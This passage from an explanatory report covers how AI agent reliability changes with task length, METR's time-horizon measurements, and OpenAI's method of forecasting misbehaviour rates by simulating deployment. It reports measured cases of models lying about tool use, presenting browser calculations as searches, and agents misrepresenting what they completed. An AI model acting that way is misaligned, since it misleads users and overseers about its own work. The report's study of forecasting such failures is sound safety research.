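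These estimates all assume that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task made up of the same steps. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The first 24 steps of each 48-step chain were identical to a 24-step chain.

Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the chain had only those steps, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the chain had 48. If the failure rate per step were constant, the 87% result would imply that at least 76% of runs get all 48 steps right, which is more than the share that got even the first 24 right. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs with the first 48 steps right fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps.

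The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of the loss, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. Unlike extra load cycles on metal, a longer task therefore also changes the input from the start, which is a small distribution shift. The experiments cover only two fairly small models and one artificial kind of task, so the size of the effect in METR's tasks is unknown.

### METR's measurements in 2026

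METR's current tests use more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs per task. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had already noted in January, when it introduced an enlarged set of tasks, that few were difficult enough for the latest models.

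METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends over time, METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same, but these trends give little indication of how short the 99% horizon is today.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

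If the failure rate were constant, a shift that halved the half-life would square every success rate. For an agent with a half-life of 100 minutes, success would fall from 93% to 87% on 10-minute tasks, but from 25% to 6% on 200-minute tasks. A company could therefore see little harm in a trial with short tasks and much more when it assigns long ones. To predict the larger drop, it would need the half-life for its own work, which METR's software tasks do not provide.

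### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has published forecasts of failure rates together with the rates it observed after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
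3. Have a grading model count the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour, and use these rates as the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecasts the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, such as lying about the use of tools. OpenAI fixed these forecasts before looking at the observed rates, although it had updated the procedure after the model's release. It also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

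The wide range of rates inflates this correlation, so a stricter test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. They did better on large changes, where accuracy matters more, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

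The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from changes in users' prompts. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with those from the older conversations. Changing the conversations alone caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

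This is encouraging for an update to an existing chatbot with much the same users, but Williams and colleagues caution that it is not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do. The data exclude business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding product Codex. The rates often varied more during a single deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

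The simulation cannot measure misbehaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Forecasting such failures would require extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues, which OpenAI's comparison does not test.

A larger shift had a larger effect. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the forecasts with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The correlation with observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11, so the old conversations were still useful for forecasting behaviour in ordinary chat. But WildChat contains little work done by agents, and for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to that work, such as agents misrepresenting what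 they had completed, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds.
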